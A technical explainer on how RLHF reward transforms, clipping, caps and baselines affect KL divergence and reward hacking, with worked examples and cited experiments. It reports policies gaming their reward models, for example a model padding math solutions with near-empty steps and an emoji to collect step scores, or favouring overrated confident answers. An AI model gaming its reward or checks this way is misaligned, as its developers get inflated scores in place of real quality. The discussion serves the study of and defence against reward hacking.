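All the KL limits describe a policy that maximizes the objective, which training may not find. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence for a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to this maximum, but PPO and GRPO gained much less reward at the same KL divergence, even after an extensive search for good settings. A policy trained with PPO or GRPO may therefore move far from its starting point and gain much less reward than that distance allows, and a bound on the reward doesn't prevent this.

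### The one-sided limit of the log-sigmoid

The log-sigmoid reward is at most 0 but has no lower bound, so B is infinite and the limits above don't apply. The formula for the optimum gives another one. For any reward u, the KL divergence of the optimal policy is the average of u/β under that policy, minus log Z. With the log-sigmoid, the first part is never positive, so

KL(π\* ‖ π0) ≤ −log E_π0[σ(r − r_ref)^(1/β)]

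Suppose the starting policy's chances of beating the reference are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The limit is then log(1 + 1/β), or 1.1, 3.0 and 5.3 nats for the three values of β in the table. The actual KL divergences are 0.43, 2.1 and 4.3 nats. At β = 0.005, the optimal policies for the log-sigmoid and the sigmoid are almost exactly the same distance from the starting policy. At least in this example, the log-sigmoid's lack of a lower bound would not explain why it declined in Fu and colleagues' test while PAR held up.

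The lower bound on the reward has little effect on KL divergence because a policy can avoid bad responses while staying close to the starting policy. A policy that never gives the worst tenth of the starting policy's responses, and keeps the rest in the same proportions, has a KL divergence of only 0.11 nats from the starting policy.

The reference level matters much more, and the limit on the policy's movement varies from prompt to prompt. If one response in 1,000 always beats the reference and the others always lose, the limit is 6.9 nats at every β. If every response has a 12% chance of winning, the limit at β = 0.005 is about 425 nats, but the optimal policy doesn't move because all responses earn the same reward.

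### Rare and enormous errors

The KL penalty can fail completely if a few scoring errors are large enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every a > 0 as x grows. Normal distributions are not heavy-tailed, and neither is the earlier mixture of ordinary and large normal errors.

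The proof constructs a policy that hacks rarely but gains a great deal each time. It takes all responses that score above a threshold t and raises their combined probability to c/t, where c is a constant. Within this group and within the rest, the responses keep their original proportions. The group's average score is above t, so it adds at least about c to the overall average. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

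(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(score > t)]

For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty goes to zero as t rises, but the gain does not.

For example, suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, and c is 10. Responses that score above t then average 1.5t.

| Threshold t | Probability above t before | Probability above t after | Gain in average score | KL divergence | Largest gain if scores stop at 20 |
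|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 nats | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 0.1% | 15 | 0.020 nats | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 nats | 0.0002 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the starting policy 99,999 times out of 100,000. If the extreme scores come from errors, the average quality of its responses hardly changes, even though the proxy reward has risen by 15. Increasing c can make this gain arbitrarily large. Z(x) is then infinite, so the standard objective has no best policy at any β.

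If no response can score above B, the group's average score cannot exceed t once t is larger than B. Moving a share c/t of the probability to the group then raises the average reward by at most B · c/t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. More generally, the limit on the gain implies that raising the average reward by half of its range requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5 nats.

The ceiling must apply to each response's reward separately. Kwa and colleagues show that applying a bounded function to the average reward does not solve the problem. A policy can use a few extreme responses to raise the average until the function is almost flat. It can then reduce its KL divergence by making those responses rarer and more extreme. The policy ends up with nearly the maximum reward and almost no KL penalty, but the quality of its responses has not improved.

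Bounding the reward can also discard important information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent: financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be an answer so harmful that it outweighs thousands of slightly better ones. The log-sigmoid has no lower bound, so it would still give such an answer a lower reward than a less harmful one.

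Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia-1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out more extreme scores.

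Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality keeps rising without limit as β falls if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw quality fall under strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality. In their example, quality has a standard normal distribution, and only responses within one standard deviation of the average have scoring errors, which are normal with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 8 is far more likely to come from one of these middling responses with an error of at least 7, or 3.5 standard deviations, than from a response 8 standard deviations above average. As selection becomes stricter, almost every selected response comes from the middling group. The average quality of selected responses approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the responses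 at the top of that group need the smallest errors to score highly. With either limit, quality stops improving even though the tails are light.

### The best bounded reward when the scores are right

So far the bound has served to protect against errors. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ask which reward between 0 and B a developer should choose if the scores are right. They model the choice as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The developer chooses a reward, and the language model then becomes the optimal policy for that reward at a fixed β.

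In one example, a model is biased toward left-leaning answers to a political question. Before training, it gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1. Training on these values as rewards raises the neutral answer's share to only 23%, for an average value to the user of 1.23. Training on rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises its share to 69% and the average value to 1.69.

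The exaggerated rewards work because they triple the gap between the answers, which has the same effect as keeping the original values and setting β to 1/3. They also raise the KL divergence from 0.07 to 1.0 nats. With only two answers, the example can't show that a different shape of reward is better than a smaller β.

Wang, Lin and colleagues' theorem covers any finite number of responses. Let U(y) be the user's value for response y and let m be the average value under the trained policy. A small increase in the reward u(y) changes that average at the rate

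π(y) · (U(y) − m)/β

Raising the reward helps for responses whose value is above the policy's average, m, and lowering it helps for those below. The developer should therefore give every response above m the maximum reward B and every response below it 0. Changing the rewards changes the policy and therefore m, so the threshold has to equal the average value of the resulting policy. Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that exactly one threshold meets this condition, and they estimate it from samples of the starting policy.

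Suppose the values of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold is then σ(B/(2β)). With B = 1 and β = 0.5, the threshold and the average value under the trained policy are both 0.73. Using the values themselves as the reward gives an average of 0.66.

However, the step also moves the policy further, to a KL divergence of 0.46 nats instead of 0.15. If the developer kept the original values and reduced β to about 0.26, the policy would reach the same KL divergence with a higher average value, 0.76. In general, among all policies with a given KL divergence, the one with the highest average value has the form π0 · exp(U/β′) for some β′. The theorem identifies the best reward for a fixed range and β, not for a fixed KL divergence. A developer who trusts the scores and can choose β freely does not need a step.

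The step is also risky if the highest scores are unreliable. When B/β is 20, only the top 0.005% of the starting policy's responses score above the threshold in the example. If most of those have large scoring errors, the step gives the maximum reward mostly to responses that should not get it. Wang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their framework relies on a reward model that reflects human values.

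The experiments replaced the step with a sigmoid, B · σ(α(U − m)), where m is the estimated threshold and α sets the steepness. With a large B, very steep curves made the results worse. The experiments used the curve to steer Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct during text generation, without training the models. In two tests on Qwen3-8B, centering the curve on the estimated threshold instead of the average score raised the final reward from 3.30 to 3.40 in one test and from 3.18 to 3.37 in the other.

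The reward model that guided these responses also scored them. When a different reward model did the scoring, the improvement over the unshaped reward was 0.20 points in one test and 0.06 in another. GPT-4 rated the shaped method's responses as better than or tied with the unshaped method's in about 67% of comparisons on average.

The KL limit is also much looser for this kind of steering because the method applies a bounded reward at every token. Wang, Lin and colleagues describe the limit as being of order B/β, but their proof gives T · B/β for a response of T tokens. With 128 tokens, B = 10 and β = 1, the limit is 1,280 nats.

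### When β is very small

As β approaches zero, the choice between strictly increasing transforms stops mattering. If one response has even a slightly higher transformed reward than another, the factor exp((u₁ − u₂)/β) grows without limit. All of these transforms rank the same response highest, so the optimal policy approaches always giving that response. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this preference collapse, because the policy ignores the preferences of any minority that would have chosen differently.

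The transform changes how small β must be to move the policy by a given amount. If two responses score 4 and 6 points above the reference, training on raw scores with β = 0.87 multiplies the odds of the second over the first by 10. The sigmoid shrinks the gap between them from 2 to 0.016, so the same factor requires β = 0.0067. Fu and colleagues use β = 0.005, which multiplies the odds by about 22.

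A hard ceiling behaves differently because every response that reaches it gets exactly the same reward. As in the earlier example with a ceiling at 3, a very small β leaves only the responses at the ceiling, in the same proportions as in the starting policy. If 5% of the starting policy's responses reach the ceiling, the KL divergence never exceeds 3.0 nats. Neither the sigmoid nor the log-sigmoid sets such a limit, though computer rounding can make rewards equal where these functions are flattest.

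Bounding the reward does not prevent reward hacking at scores below the bound. Suppose a good answer scores 1 point above the reference, and a worse answer scores 2 points above it because the reward model overrates its confident tone. Their sigmoid rewards are 0.73 and 0.88, both well below the maximum of 1. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the worse answer against the better one by 20. At β = 0.005, the factor is about 10¹³.

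## Clipping rewards, from Atari games to language models

Clipping is the simplest way to bound a reward. It replaces any reward above an upper limit or below a lower limit with that limit. Researchers used it years before RLHF became common so that one program could learn many video games with very different scoring. In language-model training, clipping can also remove the incentive to pursue inaccurate reward-model scores, but this depends on where the limits are and whether they change during training.

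### One learning rate for every game

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which takes a video game's screen as input and predicts how much reward each possible move will eventually bring. It used the same network and learning algorithm for seven Atari games. During training, every positive reward counted as 1 and every negative reward as −1. A 2015 version instead clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, according to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025). Atari scores change in whole numbers, so both rules give the same rewards.

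Clipping was meant to make one learning rate work for all the games. The learning rate controls how much each error changes the network, and the size of the errors depends on the size of the rewards. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains that doubling every value a network has to predict doubles its errors and eventually also the weights of its last layer. Updates to the earlier layers depend on the product of the two, so they become four times as large. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) reports that Atari high scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. A learning rate that suits one game could therefore be useless in another.

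However, clipping removes the difference between large and small rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points and eating a pellet earns 10, but after clipping both earn 1. A route with five pellets then counts five times as much as a route with one ghost. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that clipping makes the program maximize how often it earns a reward, not the total. This is a good rule of thumb for Atari games, but they see no reason to expect the same elsewhere.

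Researchers nevertheless continued to clip rewards. *An Adaptive Clipping Approach for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2018) notes that OpenAI Baselines, a reinforcement learning code library, clipped Atari rewards by default. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still clipped rewards to −1, 0 or 1 for training but reported the raw game scores as results.

### Keeping large rewards distinct

van Hasselt and colleagues proposed to rescale the values that the network has to predict and leave the rewards alone. They called the method Pop-Art. The network's last layer produces a normalized prediction n, and the actual prediction is s · n + m, where m and s are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the target values.

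When a much larger reward arrives, m and s change, which by itself would change all the network's predictions. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the last layer's weights and bias at the same time. Suppose m is 0, s is 2 and n is 1.5, so the network predicts 3. If m rises to 10 and s to 20, the adjustment changes n to −0.35, and the prediction is still 3. The network learns from the new reward only after this adjustment.

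The running estimates also limit the size of a normalized target. If each new value has weight w in the running averages, the normalized target cannot exceed √((1 − w)/w), which is about 100 for w = 0.0001. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that Pop-Art could replace reward clipping without reducing overall performance.

Pohlen and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, instead compress the values with a function that resembles a square root:

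h(z) = sign(z) · (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz, with ε = 0.01

A value of 1 becomes 0.42 and a value of 1,600 becomes 55. Large values shrink a lot but remain distinct, because the slope never falls below ε. Since h preserves the order of values, compressing them doesn't change which move is best in a game without chance, but it can in a game with chance. A guaranteed 40 points has a compressed value of 5.8, while an even chance of 100 points or nothing has an average compressed value of 5.0. The program would take the 40 points, although the gamble is worth 50 on average.

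Changing the raw score in Atari can only distort the objective, because that score is what researchers want to maximize. RLHF uses a proxy that becomes unreliable at high scores, so losing some distinctions among those scores may be an advantage. Pop-Art would help PPO's critic handle large reward-model scores, but the policy would have the same incentive to exploit the reward model.

### PPO's other clips

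PPO contains two clips that have nothing to do with the size of the reward. The first is the limit on the ratio of new to old probabilities. For a token with advantage A, PPO maximizes

min(ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

Fu and colleagues used an ε of 0.2, so a token with a positive advantage gains nothing more from the current batch once its probability has risen by 20%.

The second clip limits the critic's updates. Let V be the critic's current prediction, V_old its prediction before the update, and G its target return. The critic's loss is the larger of two squared errors, (V − G)² and (clip(V, V_old − δ, V_old + δ) − G)². Suppose V_old is 1, δ is 0.2 and G is 3. Once V passes 1.2, the second error is larger and stays at 3.24 as V approaches 3, so training on this example no longer raises V.

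Both clips apply to each batch separately. If twenty batches in a row each raise a rare token's probability by 20%, the token ends up 38 times as likely. A response with an inflated score can therefore keep gaining probability in small steps throughout training. Unlike clipping the reward, neither clip changes which policy maximizes the objective.

### What a hard cap removes

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, normalize the reward model's score before they clip it:

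clip((r − mean) / standard deviation, −δ, δ)

The limits are fixed on the normalized scale, but they move on the raw scale whenever the mean or standard deviation changes. With a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1.5 and δ = 2, the limits are raw scores of −1 and 5. If the mean rises to 6, they move to 3 and 9.

Developers also clip hand-designed rewards. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Indian company Gnani.AI trained a language model to judge pairs of responses. The judge earned 4 points for picking the better response and lost points for inaccurate ratings. Raj and colleagues clipped the reward for any readable verdict to between −6 and 4 and gave an unreadable verdict −8. The main terms combined cannot exceed 4, so only the lower limit has any effect. Without it, a very inaccurate verdict could score lower than an unreadable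 one, and the judge might learn to write unreadable verdicts when its ratings were likely to be inaccurate.

Capping a reward model's score has a more drastic effect, because all responses that score above the cap earn the same reward. The table shows the advantages GRPO would calculate for groups of four responses, with and without a cap of 5.

| Raw scores | Advantages without the cap | Advantages with the cap |
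|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.63, 0, 0.82, 0.82 |
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4.99, 6, 7, 8 | −1.34, −0.44, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |

In the first group, the policy still learns to avoid the two weaker responses but has no preference between the two best. In the second, it learns nothing from the reward, and only the KL penalty affects it. In the third, one response is 0.01 below the cap, and GRPO turns this tiny difference into a full-sized penalty because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In another run, Raj and colleagues set a minimum of 0.05 for the divisor to avoid such amplification. Here, that minimum would reduce the penalty from −1.73 to −0.15.

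A cap on the raw score has the same problem as an uncentered log-sigmoid, because each prompt's arbitrary offset determines how many responses reach the flat part of the curve. Subtracting a reference score before clipping would avoid this.

### A fixed ceiling and a moving window

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for two epochs on the reward min(r, c), where c is a fixed ceiling such as 5. Lowering the ceiling reduced the proxy reward and raised the win rate. In their main comparison, training on the raw score began to show reward hacking at a proxy reward of about 6, so a ceiling of 5 would stop rewarding higher scores shortly before that point. Another reward model may need a different ceiling, since its scores may differ in offset and scale.

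The clip in their main comparison instead used moving limits, set one standard deviation above and below the running mean. The run's best checkpoint reached a length-controlled win rate of 70.6% on AlpacaEval, but the run ended at a win rate of 0.0%. By the end of the epoch, the average response was more than three times as long as the starting policy's.

Fu and colleagues did not test why the two kinds of clipping gave such different results. The most likely reason is that the window moves up with the average score. It limits how far one response can stand out from the others, but not how high the average can rise. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and their average rises from 2 to 8 during training. The window then moves from 1–3 to 7–9. At every stage, a response half a point better than average earns half a point more than an average one. A fixed ceiling of 5 would give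 both responses the same reward once the average had passed 5.

A mean calculated over the whole run would lag behind the policy. Many new responses would then score above the window and get equal rewards, which would slow the rise until the window caught up. The normalize-then-clip formula has the same weakness if its mean and standard deviation come from recent responses.

The window's lower limit may also have done harm. In this example, a nonsense response that scores 10 points below average gets a clipped reward only 1 point below average. Training would discourage such a response less than it would with the raw score or with an upper limit alone.

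The moving limits may be only part of the explanation. Fu and colleagues tested the ceilings alongside runs with a larger β than in the main comparison, so the ceiling runs may also have had a stronger KL penalty. Running both clips with the same β would show whether the stronger penalty contributed.

### When every step earns a reward

Limiting each reward does not limit the total if a policy can collect any number of rewards. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in mathematical reasoning, as described in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution for correctness, up to a maximum of 1. The policy received the sum of these scores, plus a separate reward for a correct final answer.

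Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, trained with PPO, learned to pad its solutions. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote short steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9, and then single words and an emoji, which still scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The step scores added up to 146, so the solution must have had well over 100 steps. In the main training runs, a correct answer earned 5 points, and 42 empty steps at 0.12 each would earn more than that.

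Gao, Xu and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and caps the result at zero:

min(r_step − η, 0)

With η = 0.5, a step that scores 0.98 gets a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.12 gets −0.38. Extra steps can never raise the total, and poor ones lower it. The subtraction is essential because a cap that left the rewards positive would still reward every additional step. If the threshold is so high that even sound steps lose points, the policy can raise its total by leaving steps out.

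The second remedy, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except for the last two steps. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing beyond the reward for a correct answer. If four steps score 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, they get 0.2, −0.1, 0.8 and 0. These add up to 0.9, the first step's score, and the sum would be the same however many steps followed.

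PPO credits each step with the rewards from that point onward, so the steps after the first still matter. From the second step, these rewards add up to −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7, which is the second step's own score. Each step before the last therefore gets credit for its own score and for a correct final answer, but not for the scores of later steps.

The table shows the share of problems solved on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. "Greedy" means the model always chose the most likely next token, and "sampled" means it drew tokens at random according to their probabilities. Training lasted five epochs, but the result for raw step scores is from the first epoch, before accuracy fell further.

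| Training reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Correct answer + raw step scores | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Correct answer + normalized step scores | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Correct answer + Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Correct answer + Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Correct answer + Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Both remedies prevented the collapse, but normalizing the step scores only delayed it. After two epochs, the policy trained on normalized scores still solved 29.7% of problems with greedy decoding.

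Using both remedies improved greedy decoding by only 0.9 percentage points over rewarding correct answers alone. MATH's test set has 5,000 problems, so sampling error alone is about 0.65 points on each result. Both remedies together also beat the correct-answer reward on five other Qwen models, except for greedy decoding with Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct. These results make a real benefit more likely, but the remedies' clearest effect is to stop the step scores from doing harm.

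### Capping rewards during text generation

Wang, Lin and colleagues tested caps without training a policy. They used Alignment as Reward-Guided Search (ARGS), which steers a language model as it generates text. For each of the most likely next tokens, ARGS uses the reward model to score the text as if it ended with that token. It multiplies the score by 1/β, adds the logarithm of the token's probability, and chooses the token with the highest total.

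The language model was Qwen3-8B, and the prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Wang, Lin and colleagues increased the steering strength, 1/β, from 0.5 to 2 and had GPT-4 compare 300 responses with the model's unsteered responses. At 0.5, reward hacking did not occur even without a cap. With stronger steering, the uncapped reward kept rising, but the share of responses that GPT-4 rated as at least equal to the unsteered ones fell below 40%.

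Capping each token's reward at 5 or 2 lowered the average score from the reward model but improved GPT-4's verdicts under strong steering. With the cap at 2, no reward hacking appeared at any steering strength tested.

The formula for choosing tokens suggests why the lower cap worked better. At 1/β = 2, a token whose score reaches a cap of 2 gains 4 over a token that scores 0. It can be chosen over that token only if the language model gives it at least 1/55 of the other token's probability, since e⁴ ≈ 55. With a cap of 5, about 1/22,000 would be enough. Tokens at the cap all get the same reward, so the choice among them depends only on the language model's probabilities. The cap doesn't limit negative scores, so a very negative score can still rule out a likely token.

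Because ARGS has no critic whose task the cap could make easier, the cap must have helped in this experiment by limiting how strongly the reward model could override the language model.

In a separate test on questions from Reddit, Wang, Lin and colleagues compared capping with their sigmoid-shaped reward. With ARGS, the average score was 3.26 without a cap, 3.29 with one and 3.40 with the sigmoid. With controlled decoding, which trains a second network to predict the final score, the averages were 3.10, 2.96 and 3.37. They conclude that a cap discards useful differences between good responses. However, the guiding reward model again did the scoring, so we can't tell from these figures whether the responses became worse. In the test with GPT-4, capping had also lowered the reward model's score, but GPT-4's verdicts improved.

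## Centering and normalizing rewards during training

Most RLHF code shifts or rescales reward-model scores, even when it doesn't clip them or pass them through a nonlinear function. Developers may do this once, when they finish the reward model, or at every training step, using the average and spread of a batch or of the responses to one prompt. Subtracting an average mainly makes policy updates less noisy. Dividing by a standard deviation has a larger effect because it changes how much each prompt counts and can cancel much of the effect of a saturating transform.

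### Setting the zero point of a reward model

The simplest correction adds the same constant to every score. For *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI shifted their reward model's scores so that summaries written by people averaged zero. Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT in 2022, using responses written by labellers. But a single constant can't remove offsets that differ between prompts. If the human-written texts for two prompts score 4 and −4, their average is already zero, so the correction leaves both scores unchanged.

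A shift of this kind doesn't change the optimum, but it matters if the code mixes scores with fixed numbers. Suppose a developer gives every unfinished response a reward of −1. The policy learns to finish its responses if finished ones score around 3, but learns not to finish them if they score around −5.

The penalty on paired scores that Eisenstein and colleagues used acts on each prompt's offset instead. It adds this term to the reward model's loss, with a small positive η:

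η · (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))²

If the two scores are m + d/2 and m − d/2, where m is their average and d is the gap between them, the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on d and the penalty equals 4ηm². The penalty therefore pulls the average to zero without shrinking the gap. The paper prints this term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximized, which would push the average away from zero, but the intention is clear from the text. The L2 penalty in Fu and colleagues' comparison squares each score separately, which gives a sum of 2m² + d²/2, so it also shrinks the gap.

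Taking the median score of several reward models, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, can fail if the models don't share a zero point. If three models have offsets of −5, 0 and 5 on some prompt, the median will nearly always be the second model's score, so the other two will rarely affect the result. Reward models fitted to ratings of single responses, such as factuality labels, don't have this problem because the ratings fix the offset. TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, now includes the centering penalty as an option.

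The penalty can distort scores when a prompt has several pairs of unequal quality. If one pair contains two good responses and another contains two bad ones, the penalty pulls both pairs' average scores toward zero, although the good pair should score higher. A small η limits this distortion.

### Whitening a batch

Whitening subtracts the mean of a batch and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a batch contains two responses to each of two prompts, with scores of 3 and 5 for the first prompt and −5 and −3 for the second. The batch mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 4.1, so the whitened scores are 0.73 and 1.21 for the first prompt and −1.21 and −0.73 for the second. The worse response to the first prompt has a positive score, and the better response to the second has a negative one. The difference between the two prompts' means also inflates the standard deviation, which shrinks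 the gap within each prompt from 2 to 0.49. Subtracting each prompt's own mean first would give a standard deviation of 1 and leave the gaps at 2.

PPO usually avoids the first problem because its critic predicts most of each prompt's offset. Developers can then whiten the advantages instead of the rewards, as Fu and colleagues did in their PPO code. By then PPO has already added the KL penalty to the reward, so whitening rescales both together and keeps the balance between them. Whitening the reward model's score before adding the penalty changes that balance.

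Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divided rewards by a running standard deviation in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*. The standard deviation kept growing during training, which shrank the rewards, and the policy learned better without the division. If the standard deviation rises from 1 to 4, for example, the effect is the same as multiplying the KL coefficient β by 4.

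### Why a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged

Subtracting a separate number from the rewards for each prompt doesn't change the average policy update, as long as that number doesn't depend on the sampled response.

For one prompt, let u(y) be the reward for response y. The average reward is Σ π(y) · u(y). Since ∇π = π · ∇log π, the gradient of the average reward with respect to the policy's parameters is

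E[u(y) · ∇log π(y)]

An algorithm can therefore sample a response, calculate u(y) · ∇log π(y), and move the parameters in that direction. This method is called REINFORCE. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward changes the expected update by −b · E[∇log π(y)], which is zero:

E[∇log π(y)] = Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The last steps hold because the probabilities always add up to 1. If the baseline is random but independent of y, the expected change is still zero, because it equals −E[b] times the same zero.

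The baseline does affect how much individual updates vary. For example, a prompt might have two responses, A with a reward of 11 and B with a reward of 10. The policy has one parameter, θ, with π(A) = σ(θ), and starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of 50%. Then ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

| Baseline | Update if A is the sample | Update if B is the sample | Average update | Variance |
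|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | −5.0 | 0.25 | 27.6 |
| 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 30 | −9.5 | 10.0 | 0.25 | 95.1 |

Without a baseline, each update mostly reinforces whichever response was sampled, and the small preference for A appears only after averaging many samples. With a baseline of 10.5, every update is exactly right, but a bad baseline makes the updates noisier than having none.

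The average reward is usually a good baseline but not always the best. If A had a probability of 90%, the average would be 10.9, but a baseline of 10.1 would remove all the variance, because the same advantage produces a much larger update for the rare response B than for A.

### Four ways to choose a baseline

PPO uses a learned critic as its baseline. The methods in the table compute the baseline from sampled responses, so they don't need a second network to estimate it.

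| Method | Number subtracted from the score | Extra sampling | Tracks the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive rewards | mean score of k responses from the starting policy | k responses per prompt, before training | no |
| ReMax | score of the current policy's greedy response | one response per prompt at each step | yes |
| RLOO | mean score of the other samples for the prompt | at least two samples per prompt | yes |
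| GRPO | mean score of all samples for the prompt | at least two samples per prompt | yes |

*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward of the greedy response as its baseline. The current policy produces this response by always picking the most likely next token. The response doesn't depend on the sample, so the proof applies. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the method relies on three features of RLHF: sampling is fast, each token leads to a known next state, and the reward covers the whole response. But the greedy response may not be typical. If it scores 5 when sampled responses average 3, most samples will have a negative advantage, which makes updates noisier but not wrong on average.

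*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) applied REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) to RLHF. RLOO samples several responses to a prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each response. Because the samples are independent, this baseline also meets the condition of the proof.

GRPO's group mean doesn't quite meet it, since each response contributes to its own baseline. For a group of G responses, though,

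r_i − mean of all = ((G − 1)/G) · (r_i − mean of the others)

With scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, subtracting the group mean gives −3, −1, 1 and 3, and subtracting the leave-one-out baseline gives −4, −1.33, 1.33 and 4. Each value in the first set is 3/4 of the matching value in the second. If all groups have the same size, using the group mean only makes the reward part of the update smaller by a constant factor. The important difference between RLOO and GRPO is that GRPO then divides by the standard deviation.

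### Contrastive rewards

Shen and colleagues used a baseline that stayed fixed during PPO. For each prompt, they sampled up to five responses from the starting policy, averaged their scores, and subtracted that average from the score of each response during PPO. They argue that this has benefits beyond reducing variance, such as penalizing scores the reward model is unsure about.

Their argument uses a reward that is either 0 or 1. Let c₀ be the chance that a bad response wrongly gets 1 and c₁ the chance that a good one wrongly gets 0. They show that the average contrastive reward contains the factor 1 − c₀ − c₁, so it shrinks as errors become more common. But the raw reward already contains this factor. With c₀ = 0.1 and c₁ = 0.2, good responses earn 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.1, so the errors shrink the gap between them from 1 to 0.7. Subtracting the same baseline from both doesn't change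 the gap.

The experiments nevertheless favored contrastive rewards. The policy was Llama 7B. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses in both orders, and three people judged the pairs it tied or judged inconsistently. Contrastive rewards won 32.4% of harmlessness comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 14.7%. On helpfulness, they won 58.0% and lost 35.0%. Each test used about 100 prompts, so the sampling error on these leads is roughly 7 to 10 points. The paper gives the helpfulness lead as 18.5 points in one place and 23 in another.

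The size of the improvement depended on the automatic judge. On Anthropic's comparisons, contrastive rewards beat PPO on 54.4% of prompts when judged by the reward model UltraRM, and on 77.2% when judged by another reward model, PairRM. With Mistral-7B-Instruct as the policy, the MT-Bench score was 6.90 with contrastive rewards and 6.88 with PPO, while the average success rate of attempts to elicit dangerous answers fell from 11.6% to 4.3%.

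These results don't isolate the effect of centering, because Shen and colleagues also multiplied the centered reward by a factor λ, the running mean of the raw score divided by the running mean of the centered score. Suppose the starting policy's raw scores average 3. When the policy has improved by 0.1 points, λ is 3.1/0.1 = 31, and when it has improved by 1 point, λ is 4. At a fixed β, the KL penalty would therefore be very weak relative to the reward at first and then become stronger. Wang and colleagues tested centering alone and found that it made no difference.

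The factor λ also depends on the arbitrary offset that centering removed. If the starting scores averaged 0, λ would always be 1. If they averaged −3, λ would be −2 after an improvement of 1 point, and training would reward worse responses unless the code prevented it. Some of the reported gain could come from this change in the effective β.

The number of starting responses should also matter little in theory, because even a noisy average is one fixed number per prompt, which the critic can learn to predict. But Shen and colleagues generally found larger improvements with more responses, which again suggests that something other than centering was involved.

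### Centering and reward hacking

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes centering as removing "systematic biases in the reward signal", but centering only removes a bias that affects all responses to a prompt equally. Suppose the reward model adds 3 points to any answer written as a list. A list that deserves a score of 3 gets 6, and a better answer in plain prose gets 4. Subtracting their average of 5 gives 1 and −1, so the policy still learns to write lists. By removing noise, centering may even help the policy exploit the reward model faster.

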